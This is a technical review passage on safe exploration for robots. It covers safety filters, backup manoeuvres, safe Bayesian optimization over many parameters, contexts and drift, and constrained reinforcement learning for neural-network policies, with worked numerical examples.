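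Many filters skip this correction or rely on a general safety margin instead. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses a filter while moving a group of humanoids around obstacles. The filter holds each command until the next update and treats a remotely controlled robot in the group as stationary in the meantime. The paper therefore describes it as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) compared six filters in simulation and found that delayed obstacle positions, noisy distances and crowding could all change how safely the robot behaved.

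Sukhija and colleagues add a margin to Ξ to account for noisy state measurements. If the current and stored measurements could each be off by up to 0.02, the margin is 0.04, which reduces the permitted distance from x_s in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.21. The guarantee then also depends on the probability that the errors stay within this range. Another approach is to use the filter during training so that the robot needs it less afterwards. *CBF-RL* (2025) does this with neural-network policies, which a later section covers.

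### When no backup works

Every method in this section assumes that the robot has at least one safe action available at the start of each step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) criticises an earlier method for assuming that an emergency stop works in any state. For example, a robot cannot stop in mid-jump, and a bicycle falls over if it stops.

One solution is to make sure the robot can finish a manoeuvre before it starts. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested this on a Go2 that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, with 1,000 simulated attempts for each of three filters. The first filter only avoided danger, and it rarely let the robot complete the jump. The second also required the robot to reach the other side. The robot often did, but it could fall on landing because the filter ignored what happened after the crossing. The third required the robot to cross safely, land safely and stay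 safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often than the other two. The real robot also made the jump with this filter in a demonstration.

If an unexpected push has already removed every safe option, the filter can still reduce the damage. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, 0.3 metres from a wall, cannot stop in time if its maximum braking is 2 metres per second squared. Full braking would still lower its impact speed to about 1 metre per second and more than halve the energy of the collision. A predictive filter that accepts only perfectly safe plans would find none here. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem that allows safety violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, which guides the system back towards states where the original filter works. The paper demonstrates the method only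 in numerical examples.

*FAITH* (2026) trained a filter for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. When no safe action remains, the filter is trained to choose the action with roughly the lowest predicted peak harm. In one hardware demonstration, the robot recovered from a light push without hitting nearby boxes. The paper reports no hardware statistics on safety or harm.

### What to record after an intervention

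An interrupted run does not show how dangerous the setting would have been if the run had continued. Suppose an uncertified setting would have tilted a robot to 35 degrees, but the backup took over and the tilt peaked at 20 degrees. If the computer recorded 20 degrees as the peak tilt for that setting, the model would wrongly treat it as safe and might certify nearby settings too.

On the pendulum, Baumann and colleagues recorded each interrupted run as having a danger value exactly at the limit and a reward of zero, lower than that of any completed run. This steers the search away from similar settings, but the values are invented, and some of those settings may be good. GoSafeOpt instead leaves interrupted runs out of the model and keeps a list of settings to skip until it has better backups. Its model stays accurate, but the search may use several runs on neighbouring settings that fail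 in the same way.

Filters distort data less visibly, because the run continues. Half a metre from the wall, the filter slows the robot to 1 metre per second whether a setting requests 1.5 or 3, so the two settings' results look the same. The engineer can record both the requested and applied commands and score the size of the correction separately. Some policy-learning methods, including the one in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, treat a backup's takeover as the end of the run, so the policy gets no credit for what the backup does. If the filter stays on the robot permanently, the combined results of the setting and the filter are the right ones to optimize. An engineer who plans to remove the filter has to test the final setting again without it, starting at low speeds or with plenty of space.

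## Tuning many parameters and retuning after changes

Most of the searches described so far tuned two to four parameters on a robot whose task and hardware stayed the same. A walking robot or a motor drive can easily have six gains that affect one another, and their best values may change with the payload, the speed or the wear in a joint. Stenger and colleagues found that the vast majority of hardware studies tuned fewer than 10 parameters. The largest hardware problem they know of is from a 2021 study of autonomous racing, which they classify as local search rather than safe exploration. Studies of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization typically tune more than 100 parameters, but in simulation.

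### Why a grid stops working

SafeOpt calculates bounds for every setting on a grid. With 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 50² (2,500) settings, and six give 50⁶ (about 15.6 billion). The robot would run only a few dozen of these, but the computer would need predictions for all of them before each test. At a million predictions per second, that would take more than four hours per test. Storing an upper and a lower bound for every setting would take about 250 gigabytes for each score.

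The other difficulty is that each test covers a smaller fraction of the range as parameters are added, and a faster computer would not help with this. In the worked example from earlier sections, one safe result certified every setting within 0.53 length scales of the seed. If each parameter has a range of ten length scales, the certified region with two parameters is a disc that covers 0.9 percent of the range, while with six it is a ball that covers about one ten-millionth.

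*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* explains that its algorithm mostly suits problems with few parameters, because of both computation and the need to choose a suitable model. The first remedy is to reduce the number of parameters, for example by using the same gains for several legs. If that is not enough, the engineer has to give up the parameter grid, the search for a global optimum, or some of the model's generality.

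### Letting particles search the safe set

A particle swarm replaces the grid with a small set of moving candidate settings, called particles. The search takes place entirely inside the computer, and the robot runs only the setting that the swarm finally picks. At each step, every particle updates its velocity and then moves by that amount:

new velocity = w × old velocity + c₁r₁(p − θ) + c₂r₂(q − θ)

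Here θ is the particle's current setting, p is the best setting this particle has found, and q is the best any particle has found. The weights w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The best setting could be the one with the widest gap between its bounds, as in SafeOpt. A setting whose upper bound on danger exceeds h cannot become p or q. With 100 particles and 50 steps, the computer makes 5,000 predictions instead of 15.6 billion.

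When there are many parameters, the particles have to start at or near settings that the model has already certified. In the six-parameter example, a particle placed at random would land in the certified ball about once in nine million tries.

Duivenvoorden and other researchers published a swarm version of SafeOpt in 2017. The swarm may miss the most informative setting, so the proof that SafeOpt explores everything it can safely reach no longer applies. Each test is as safe as before, because the chosen setting still has to pass the same check on its upper bound. But the swarm only reduces computation, and each hardware test still reveals as little about the rest of the range as before.

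### Searching one line at a time

LineBO (Kirschner et al., 2019) tunes many parameters through a series of one-dimensional searches. It draws a line through the current setting, runs safe Bayesian optimization along that line, moves to the best setting it finds and draws another line. With 50 settings on each line, the computer can check them all. The algorithm can choose each line's direction at random or estimate which direction improves performance fastest.

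Searching along lines doesn't cover the whole range of settings, so the result depends on where the search starts and may be a local optimum. The safety limit can also block most directions. Suppose the danger is k₁ + k₂ with a limit of 1, the performance is k₁ + 2k₂, and the search has reached k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. Raising k₂ alone is unsafe, and changing k₁ alone is either unsafe or makes performance worse. The robot can improve only by raising k₂ while lowering k₁ by at least as much but less than twice as much. About one random line in ten allows this, so the search could spend many tests on lines that offer no safe improvement.

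Wang criticises LineBO for often needing hundreds of tests, sometimes more than a thousand. If each test of a motor takes three minutes, 500 tests take 25 hours and wear the hardware. Wang was proposing a rival method, but also notes that LineBO was built for problems with 10 to 100 parameters, while coupled control loops usually have between 6 and 20. LineBO has also run on hardware. Stenger and colleagues list a free-electron laser, which produces intense light from fast electrons, among the systems tuned with safe methods.

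Local search is attractive when the engineer already has a decent controller. Stenger and colleagues note that its small steps can avoid unstable settings and tend to give continuous improvement. Small steps don't guarantee safety, however. A line can cross the safety limit very close to the starting point, so each test on the line still needs a certificate.

### Assuming that parameters act separately

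Wang's algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, keeps all the parameters in one search but changes the kernel. Its hardware test was a permanent magnet synchronous motor with three controllers, each with two gains. Each controller computes

command = k_p × current error + k_i × sum of all errors so far

The controllers form a cascade, in which the output of an outer controller becomes the target of an inner one. Changing a gain in one loop therefore changes what the other loops have to do, so tuning the loops separately can miss the best combination of gains.

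An ordinary squared-exponential kernel multiplies one factor for each parameter, so two settings count as similar only if all their parameters are similar. An additive kernel sums the factors instead. If zᵢ is the factor for parameter i, the first-order and second-order additive kernels are

first order: z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d

second order: z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + … (one term for each pair)

Higher-order kernels use groups of three or more parameters, and SafeCtrlBO adds kernels of various orders together. As a result, a test at one setting can inform predictions about settings farther away. Suppose two settings of six parameters differ in only one parameter, by three length scales. Their correlation is 0.01 under the ordinary kernel but 0.84 under the first-order kernel, because the other five parameters still match.

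This approach requires an assumption about how parameters combine, which can be unsafe for a danger score. Suppose a robot has two gains, and noise-free tests give a danger of 0.2 at the seed, 0.4 after raising only the first gain by one length scale, and 0.5 after raising only the second. The limit is 1, and β = 2. The kernels below all have a total prior variance of 1.

| Kernel | Predicted danger with both gains raised | Upper bound |
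|---|---|---|
| First order only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First and second order, equally weighted | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 1.74 |

With the first-order kernel, the two increases add up, so the model predicts a danger of 0.70 with no uncertainty. If the two gains together make the robot oscillate and the true danger is 1.3, the model classifies an unsafe setting as safe. Adding the second-order kernel allows for such an interaction and prevents the mistake here. An engineer who uses additive kernels therefore needs to include interactions wherever two loops could plausibly excite each other, although this sacrifices some of the speed.

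SafeCtrlBO also drops the search for expanders. In its first stage, it tests the most uncertain setting on the boundary of the safe set, where the upper bound on at least one danger equals h. Wang proves that this gives the same choice as searching the whole outer region, if that region is large enough. M-SafeUCB also tests at the edge of the safe set, but it needs a monotone safety variable to define that edge. The boundary rule is much quicker to compute than the expander search, but it doesn't check whether a good result could enlarge the safe set. The robot may therefore use tests on settings where the true danger is close to the limit. After a fixed number of tests, a second stage looks for the best performance in the same way as StageOpt.

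The theory does not remove the problem of many parameters. For the first stage, the theorem requires a number of tests proportional to

(β√d / ε)^d

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the accuracy. With six parameters, halving ε multiplies the requirement by at least 64. The theorem for the second stage assumes that the information gain grows only as d ln T, which is the rate for linear functions. This seems too optimistic. If the sum includes the term that multiplies all the parameters together, that term is the ordinary kernel, and adding other terms to it cannot lower the information gain.

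The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In simulation, SafeCtrlBO was competitive with other safe methods on test functions with 2, 6 and 10 parameters. On the motor, it tuned all six gains and found the best values more efficiently than the safe algorithms Wang compared it with, and no run broke the hard limit on the signal.

### Adding a known condition to the model

Sometimes the best setting depends on something that the engineer knows before the run but the algorithm does not choose, such as the payload, the terrain or the battery level. Such a condition is called a context, written z. Starting a new search for every payload would waste what the robot has learned with similar ones. The alternative is to give the model both the setting and the context, with a kernel that multiplies two factors:

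k((θ, z), (θ′, z′)) = k_θ(θ, θ′) × k_z(z, z′)

A result then counts as strong evidence only for similar settings in similar contexts. Before each run, the algorithm computes the safe set for the current context alone:

Sₙ(z) = {θ : uₙ(θ, z) ≤ h}

It then chooses a test from this set as usual. Stenger and colleagues call combining contexts with safe exploration relatively straightforward. The result is a rule that gives the best setting for each context, much like gain scheduling, in which engineers store different gains for different operating conditions.

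The worked example shows how far a certificate extends. The robot has run its seed once and measured a danger of 0. The context has its own length scale.

| Change in context, in length scales | Settings certified on either side of the seed |
|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.53 |
| 0.2 | up to 0.49 |
| 0.4 | up to 0.34 |
| 0.5 | up to 0.17 |
| 0.6 | none |

In the last row, even the seed is not guaranteed to be safe, because a setting that is safe with an empty gripper may be unsafe with a heavy load. The theory in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* assumes that the robot encounters only contexts with at least one known safe setting, so its guarantee does not hold if engineers reuse the old seed without knowing that it is safe in the new context. They can satisfy the assumption by supplying a safe seed for every context, or by having the algorithm stop for expert input when the safe set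 is empty.

If the assumption holds, the probability that every test in every context is safe is at least 1 − δ. Separate searches would not give this guarantee, because if five searches each have a 5 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25 percent. The joint guarantee requires a larger β because the confidence bounds have to hold over more combinations of setting and context.

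The robot also cannot choose which contexts it meets. If it carries a heavy load only once a month, it will need a long time to find the best setting for that load, so the bound on the number of tests depends on the order in which the contexts arrive. The bound does not include what the robot learns from similar contexts, so the search can be much faster in practice.

A context has to stay roughly constant during a run. If an arm starts empty and picks up a heavy part halfway through, a certificate for the empty arm does not cover the second half. The engineer could split the task into two runs or certify every setting for the heavier load.

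### Faster circles and different gaits

The drone's first circular flights, at 1 metre per second, had supplied safe settings for that speed. In the next experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, the researchers tried to fly the circle as fast as the safety limits allowed. They made speed a context and, before each test, set it to the highest speed at which they could use the model to certify at least one setting as safe. If they had instead added speed to the performance score and let the algorithm choose it, the search would have explored the safe settings at every speed.

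The kernel for speed had a length scale of 0.25 metres per second, which gave a factor of about 0.85 for flights that differed by 0.1 metres per second but only 0.03 for flights that differed by 0.8. Flights at 1 metre per second therefore gave almost no direct information about flights at 1.8, so the speed had to be raised in steps. This resembles a search with a monotone safety variable, but each step relied on the model's confidence bounds and not on an assumption that slower is safer.

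The search reached 1.8 metres per second, where the best setting only just met the limit on tracking error, and any higher speed would have broken it. With so little margin, another test of the same controller in slightly rougher conditions might well have exceeded the limit. The researchers report that the settings they found satisfied the constraints, but they do not give the number of flights.

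Widmer and colleagues used gaits as contexts on the Unitree Go1, the four-legged robot whose six shared gains an earlier section described. Five numbers define each gait:

- the duration of a stride
- the duty cycle, which is the fraction of the stride that a foot spends on the ground
- the timing of the second, third and fourth legs relative to the first.

This makes it possible to compare gaits by distance, so results from one gait can inform the search for the best gains for a similar one. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, while in a crawl the robot lifts one leg at a time. The best gains for the two can differ because the load on each joint differs.

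The search used a version of GoSafeOpt that has one model for all gaits but keeps a separate safe set and separate backups for each, so a backup certified for trotting does not count as one for crawling. Widmer and colleagues extended GoSafeOpt's safety and optimality guarantees to this case, again assuming that every gait has a known safe starting controller.

On the real robot, the algorithm used 50 tests each for the trot and the crawl, and none was unsafe. Widmer and colleagues describe the resulting gains as optimal for both gaits, although 50 tests in a six-parameter range can't rule out a better combination. In simulation, treating the gaits as contexts improved performance considerably. The method also outperformed other safe exploration algorithms there, with no unsafe runs of its own. The hardware result is strong evidence that safely searching six parameters is practical on a fast-moving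 robot, but weaker evidence for transfer between gaits because it covers only two.

Moving to a new machine of the same type also changes the conditions. In 2024, Menn and other researchers used LoSBO, the algorithm that bases safety on a Lipschitz constant, to tune the controller that steers a car along a path. Stenger and colleagues count this among the studies in which automatic tuning reduced the time and expertise needed to adapt a controller to a new vehicle. A starting setting that was safe on the old vehicle may not be safe on the new one, so it needs to be checked carefully.

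### When the robot itself changes

Joints wear, lubricants age and motors heat up, so controllers may need retuning. In *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, König, Ozols and colleagues (2023) explain that retuning has to be safe in high-precision machines because even one run with excessive vibration is unacceptable during operation.

If the engineer can measure the cause of a change, it is best to treat that cause as a context. For example, results from a full battery become useful again after a recharge. Often the engineer cannot measure wear and knows only how old each result is. Time differs from an ordinary context because the same moment never returns, so the robot can never recheck an old result under its original conditions.

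Old results can make a dangerous setting look safe. Suppose the true danger of one setting starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 with every test because a joint is wearing out. The limit is 1, so the setting becomes unsafe at the 27th test. The robot runs this setting repeatedly, and for simplicity each measurement equals the true danger. The model from the worked example is used here, and it assumes that the danger does not change.

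| Results that the model keeps | Last test before the algorithm reacts | True danger in that test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 1.46 |
| All, but restart after a surprising result | 31 | 1.10 |
| The last 10 | 28 | 1.04 |
| The last 5 | 24 | 0.96 |

If the model uses all the results, the average stays low long after the setting has become unsafe, and the large number of tests makes the model's uncertainty very small. Keeping only the last five results, a method called a sliding window, removes the setting from the safe set in time. Keeping the last ten allows two unsafe tests. A short window reacts faster but leaves less evidence, so the safe set is smaller and the robot has to repeat tests more often.

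In the second row, the algorithm tries to detect changes and restarts when a result is more than three standard deviations from its prediction. By then, the robot has already exceeded the limit five times. A sudden fault, such as a damaged propeller, would trigger the restart at once, but the run that reveals the fault may be dangerous. Slow drift can go unnoticed for a long time because each result differs only a little from the last. If nothing changes, this threshold gives about a 13 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tests. A low threshold is usually better because a missed change makes the robot less safe, while a false alarm leads to extra tests.

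A more gradual method adds the time of each test to the model. One common choice multiplies the kernel by

(1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

where t and t′ are the test numbers and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly results lose their value. In the worked example, a single result of 0 certifies its own setting for the next 27 tests if ε is 0.01, but only for the next 5 if ε is 0.05. The safe set therefore shrinks by itself unless the robot keeps testing. It is no longer valid to keep the lowest upper bound ever calculated for a setting, as the original SafeOpt does, because a bound that was correct last month may be wrong today.

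Stenger and colleagues say that modelling the change can work better when the engineer knows how the system drifts, and that detecting changes and restarting is promising when that knowledge is missing or unreliable. Most theory on this subject concerns regret rather than safety.

Each method weakens the safety guarantee. A model with a time factor can keep a guarantee only if its assumptions about drift are right, and a sudden fault violates them. After a restart, the usual guarantee applies again only if the safe seed is still safe on the changed robot, and it does not apply between the change and its detection. A sliding window has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the model treats the results inside the window as if the robot had not changed while they were collected.

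An engineer who can limit the speed of the drift could get a firmer guarantee by extending the rule that LoSBO uses. If danger rises by at most c per test, a result y from a test n tests ago certifies θ′ when

y + E + L × distance between θ and θ′ + c × n ≤ h

Here E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. With c = 0.02, a result loses 0.2 of its safety margin after ten tests. The rule is simple, but choosing c requires durability data or experience with similar machines, and the rule does not account for sudden faults.

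There is little hardware evidence on safe retuning under drift. Only two of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed dealt with performance that changes over time, and both used safe exploration. In one, Holzapfel and colleagues (2024) tuned the position controller of a quadcopter whose dynamics changed. Their event-triggered method discards old data when it detects a change rather than on a fixed schedule. In the other, König and colleagues (2025) worked on high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry.

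An earlier study by König and others (2021) used a rotational drive. The method combined GoOSE, which expands the safe set only towards promising settings, with a model of change over time and a particle swarm. The hardware experiments combined safe exploration with contexts, but drift was tested only in simulation, with the drive's damping changing at a constant rate. Such steady drift is the easiest kind for the model to follow, whereas a real bearing may wear slowly for months and then fail within hours.

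Racing is a demanding test of safe methods because the fastest settings are close to the limit of the tyres' grip. Puigjaner and others applied safe exploration to miniature autonomous race cars in 2025. Wischnewski and others reported safety violations in a 2019 racing study and traced them to badly chosen values in the Gaussian process model. Changes in track temperature and tyre wear make such errors more likely, because a length scale or noise level that suited the car in the morning may not suit it in the afternoon.

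### Settings that give unsteady results

A setting can also give different results from one run to the next when nothing has drifted. Aggressive gains are prone to this, but an ordinary search compares only the averages and may still prefer them. RAGoOSE, the algorithm that König and colleagues proposed in 2023, subtracts a penalty for variation:

score = f(θ) − αρ²(θ)

Here ρ²(θ) is the variance of the performance measurements at θ, and the engineer chooses α to set how heavily variance is penalized. Suppose one setting has an average performance of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.25, their scores are 7.75 and 8.75, so the steadier setting ranks higher. With α = 0, the first setting ranks higher because only the averages count.

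Nobody knows the variance in advance, so the robot runs each chosen setting k times. The algorithm records the average and sample variance of these runs and fits three Gaussian processes, one each for performance, variance and danger. It then chooses tests as GoOSE does, expanding the safe set only when the most promising setting is not yet certified as safe. The most promising setting has the highest optimistic score, which combines the upper bound on performance with the lower bound on variance.

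At the end, the algorithm recommends the certified setting with the best pessimistic score, which uses the lower bound on performance and the upper bound on variance. The performance model also gives less weight to results from noisy settings. It estimates the noise in each average as the upper bound on the variance divided by k, a cautious choice because it may overstate the noise.

With k = 4, a search over 20 settings takes 80 runs, and four runs per setting still give a poor estimate of the variation. If the four results have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7. The model improves the estimate by combining results from neighbouring settings, but only if the variance changes smoothly between them.

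RAGoOSE allows the noise in performance to vary between settings, but it assumes that the noise in the danger measurement is the same at every setting. Gains that make performance unsteady may well make the peak tilt or vibration unsteady too. König and colleagues point out that similar techniques could model this noise, but their algorithm does not include them. Their expansion step also ignores variation, on the grounds that it serves only to make better settings available. That justifies ignoring variation in performance but not in safety, because a test during expansion can still damage a machine.

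The researchers tested the method on a synthetic problem, a simulated precision drive, and a real drive used in semiconductor manufacturing, where they compared it with the machine's built-in auto-tuner. An engineer using RAGoOSE where single runs matter could compute the sample variance of the danger from the same k runs and lower h for settings where the danger varies more. This would require no extra tests, but it would leave fewer settings for the search.

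## Learning neural-network policies on robots

In all the searches described so far, an engineer chose the controller's structure and the algorithm adjusted a few of its numbers. Many walking and grasping robots instead use a neural network as their policy. The network's parameters, called weights, determine how it turns sensor readings into commands. Even a small network with 48 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 12 outputs has 81,420 weights.

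A Gaussian process over a neural network's weights would be of little use for safe exploration. Even with six parameters, one safe test certified only about a ten-millionth of the range as safe, and a network has far more parameters. The distance between two sets of weights is also a poor guide to how differently the robot will behave. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes hundreds of weights but leaves the robot's commands the same, while a small change to a few weights can make the robot fall.

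### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning improves a policy from the reward that the robot collects over many trials, called episodes. In state s, the policy gives each action a a probability π(a|s), and the robot draws its action at random. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm moves the weights θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[Σ (G − b) ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)]

where J is the expected total reward, G is the total reward of an episode, b is a typical total, and the sum runs over the time steps t. If an episode went better than usual, the update makes its actions more likely. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same formula works for danger, including events that concern the whole episode, such as a collision at any point.

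The robot needs to try a great many random actions to discover better behaviour, and some of them will be dangerous. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation for 5 million steps with one standard algorithm and 200 million with another, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A real robot that acts 50 times a second would have to run without a break for 28 hours to take 5 million steps, and for 46 days to take 200 million.

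### Trading reward against expected cost

The usual way to add safety is a constrained Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a
- the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ next, which depends only on the current state and action
- a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a) for each step, where the cost measures danger
- a discount factor γ, at most 1, which gives later steps less weight
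- a distribution of starting states
- a budget d for the total cost.

The task is to find the policy π that maximises

J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

Here J_r is the performance f, J_c is the danger g and d is the limit h. J_r and J_c are averages over the random actions, the robot's response and the starting state.

A common method combines them into one score with a Lagrange multiplier ν, which acts as a price on cost:

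J_r(π) − ν(J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current penalty weight ν and adjusting ν. It raises ν when the expected cost is above d and lowers it when the expected cost is below d, but never lets ν fall below zero.

Suppose that a walking robot earns a reward of 10v at speed v, where 1 is its top speed, and falls an average of 0.04v² times per episode. The limit is 0.01 falls per episode, so the best safe speed is 0.5. The combined score, which subtracts ν times the average number of falls from the reward, is highest at v = 125/ν, or at top speed when ν is below 125. The algorithm starts with ν = 0 and after each round adds 2,500 times the difference between the average falls per episode and the limit (average falls minus 0.01).

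| Round | ν | Speed | Expected falls in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.83 | 28 |
| 4 | 194 | 0.64 | 17 |
| 5 | 211 | 0.59 | 14 |

The robot would fall about 140 times in these 5,000 episodes, although the limit permits 50. It exceeds the limit in every round because ν rises only while the robot falls too often. An engineer could approach the limit from the safe side by starting with ν above 250, the correct value in this example, but would not know that value in advance. Larger adjustments to ν bring the robot near the limit sooner but can make its speed swing above and below 0.5. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar oscillations near the constraint limit on simulated benchmarks, which made it hard for most of the tested algorithms to find a consistently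 safe policy.

### What an average limit permits

A robot can fall often during training even if its policy meets the limit throughout. A limit of 0.01 falls per episode permits about 100 falls in 10,000 training episodes. For a 95 percent chance of no falls in those 10,000 episodes, the robot's average rate could be at most about one fall per 200,000 episodes.

An average also doesn't show how the cost is distributed across episodes. A budget of 1 permits a cost of 1 in every episode, or a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest. If cost measures the force of a collision, the robot might touch something lightly in every episode in the first case, and be wrecked by a single collision in the second.

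Mestres and colleagues therefore also consider a limit on the probability of a bad episode:

P(the robot stays in the safe states for the whole episode) ≥ 1 − δ

An engineer can limit the probability that an episode includes any unsafe time steps by limiting their average number. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, the probability of having any is also at most δ. However, a robot can meet the probability limit and still exceed the limit on the average. With δ = 0.01, a robot that leaves the safe states in 1 percent of episodes, for 50 steps each time, meets the probability limit but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is 50 times the limit on the average.

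Discounting weakens the link between the cost limit and safety because later violations count for less. For a ten-second episode at 50 steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 loosens Mestres and colleagues' proven bound from 1 percent to about 30 percent. They give a stricter cost limit that restores the 1 percent bound.

The probability limit still applies to each episode separately, so δ = 0.01 again permits about 100 bad episodes in 10,000. Some algorithms below guarantee with high probability that every policy they run meets its budget. This resembles SafeOpt's guarantee, but if the budget is an average of 0.01 falls per episode, the robot can fall about 100 times in 10,000 episodes without violating the guarantee.

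### Training in simulation and transferring the policy

A policy trained entirely in simulation can't do any damage until it first runs on a real robot. The usual precaution is domain randomization, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses or motor strengths.

Randomization does not make the policy safe if the constraint applies only to the average over versions. Suppose a robot never falls in nine of ten versions but falls in half of its episodes in the tenth, which has a slippery floor. The average is 0.05 falls per episode. If the real floor is just as slippery, the robot will fall ten times as often as the average.

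*SPiDR* adds a penalty where the versions disagree. Its inputs are the adjustable simulator, a distribution over its physical properties, the reward, the cost, the budget and a penalty weight w. At each simulated step, the computer also predicts the next state with several other versions and adds up the variances of the predictions, V(s, a). The training then uses the cost

c(s, a) + wV(s, a)

Any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. The policy learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends heavily on unknown physical properties, such as a sharp turn on a floor with uncertain friction.

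The safety guarantee comes from a bound on the real cost:

real expected cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average one-step error

Here L limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state, and the error is the distance between the simulated next state and the real one. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors matter. Measuring the error requires using the robot, so the variance V replaces it. If w is large enough and the real robot is close enough to the simulated versions, a policy that meets the budget in simulation with the penalty included also meets it on the robot.

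The main weakness is that all the versions can share an error. If none of them includes the play in a worn gearbox, their predictions can match perfectly and still be wrong, so the penalty would be zero where it is needed.

As, Qu and colleagues tested *SPiDR* on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, with no training on either. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. *SPiDR* kept the average cost within its budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots, which is strong evidence that a policy can look safe in simulation and be unsafe on a robot. On the Go1, *SPiDR* completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, a competing robust method run with its default settings, followed the commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, though careful tuning might have helped it.

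Mestres and colleagues also trained only in simulation, but they replaced the multiplier with a direct limit on each update. Their algorithm picks the direction ξ closest to the one that improves reward fastest, among those that satisfy

α(g − h) + ∇g·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive constants. While the danger g is below the limit h, an update may raise it by an amount that shrinks with the remaining margin. At the limit, an update may not raise it at all, and above the limit it has to lower it. The squared term allows for curvature in g.

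If the estimates of g and its gradient are accurate enough, the theory guarantees with high probability that every policy stays close to or below the limit. But for the network with 81,420 weights, the theory's formula for the number of episodes gives about 360 million before each update. This figure assumes that every gradient component lies between −1 and 1, the permitted error is 0.1 and the permitted failure probability is 0.0001 per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the formula's requirement.

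In simulation, their algorithm taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than plain PPO. On the squatting task, it was also safer than a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with very similar performance. PPO with a fixed penalty for danger did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which depended heavily on the task. The policies then ran on a real G1 and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. All the violation rates come from simulation, so the hardware runs are best treated as demonstrations.

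A simpler rule ends a training episode as soon as the robot breaks a limit, so the policy loses all later reward. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) used this rule for a bicycle robot that jumps, with limits on landing speed, mechanical power and joint position. The limits started loose and tightened gradually, because strict limits from the start could have stalled learning. The rule works only if continuing earns more reward than stopping. When most steps earn a negative reward, a policy can improve its score by breaking a limit early.

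### Acting only where a pessimistic model predicts safety

Correcting a simulator's errors requires data from the real robot, so some methods learn on the robot. They predict the robot's next state from its current state and action, rather than predicting the danger of each setting. The predictions are uncertain, so these methods treat every model within the confidence bounds as plausible and run a policy only if it would be safe under the worst of those models.

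For example, a robot might start 1 metre from a wall. The model predicts that each step moves it 0.10 metres closer, give or take 0.02. After nine steps, the best estimate is that it has moved 0.90 metres, but in the worst case it would move 1.08 metres and hit the wall, so the algorithm rejects the plan. If data from shorter runs reduce the uncertainty to 0.005 metres per step, the worst case becomes 0.945 metres and the robot can take all nine steps. The same model can be used to check any number of policies in this way, however many weights they have.

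In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues published an early method of this kind. It defined safety through a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that has to fall as the robot moves. If the function falls from every state in the region where it is below a fixed value, a robot that starts in that region stays there. The algorithm used pessimistic predictions to find such a region and enlarged it as data arrived. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the method needed a grid of states and a manual reset at every time step. Both are impractical for a robot with many joints.

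As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, removed the manual resets. Their algorithm needs at least one safe starting policy, known reward and cost functions, and limits on how irregular the robot's motion can be. It works in two stages, much like StageOpt:

1. Among the policies that the pessimistic model certifies, the robot runs the one expected to visit the most uncertain states and actions. The new data improve the model and certify more policies.
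2. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm looks for the certified policy with the highest reward.

If the assumptions hold, every policy meets the cost budget with probability at least 1 − δ, and after enough episodes the final policy is nearly the best that a safe search could reach.

The main danger is a model that underestimates its own uncertainty. *ActSafe*'s theory uses Gaussian processes, which become impractical for camera images, so the image-based version trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. Newly initialised networks contain no information about what is safe, so *ActSafe* collected 200,000 steps of data before it began to require safety. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, this would mean more than an hour of possibly unsafe driving. *ActSafe* suggests that this could happen under supervision.

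All of *ActSafe*'s experiments were simulated. With Gaussian processes, the algorithm explored a pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes without violating the safety limits, whereas a version without pessimism was unsafe. On the image-based tasks, it had far fewer violations than other methods but did not always eliminate them, and its reward was sometimes slightly lower.

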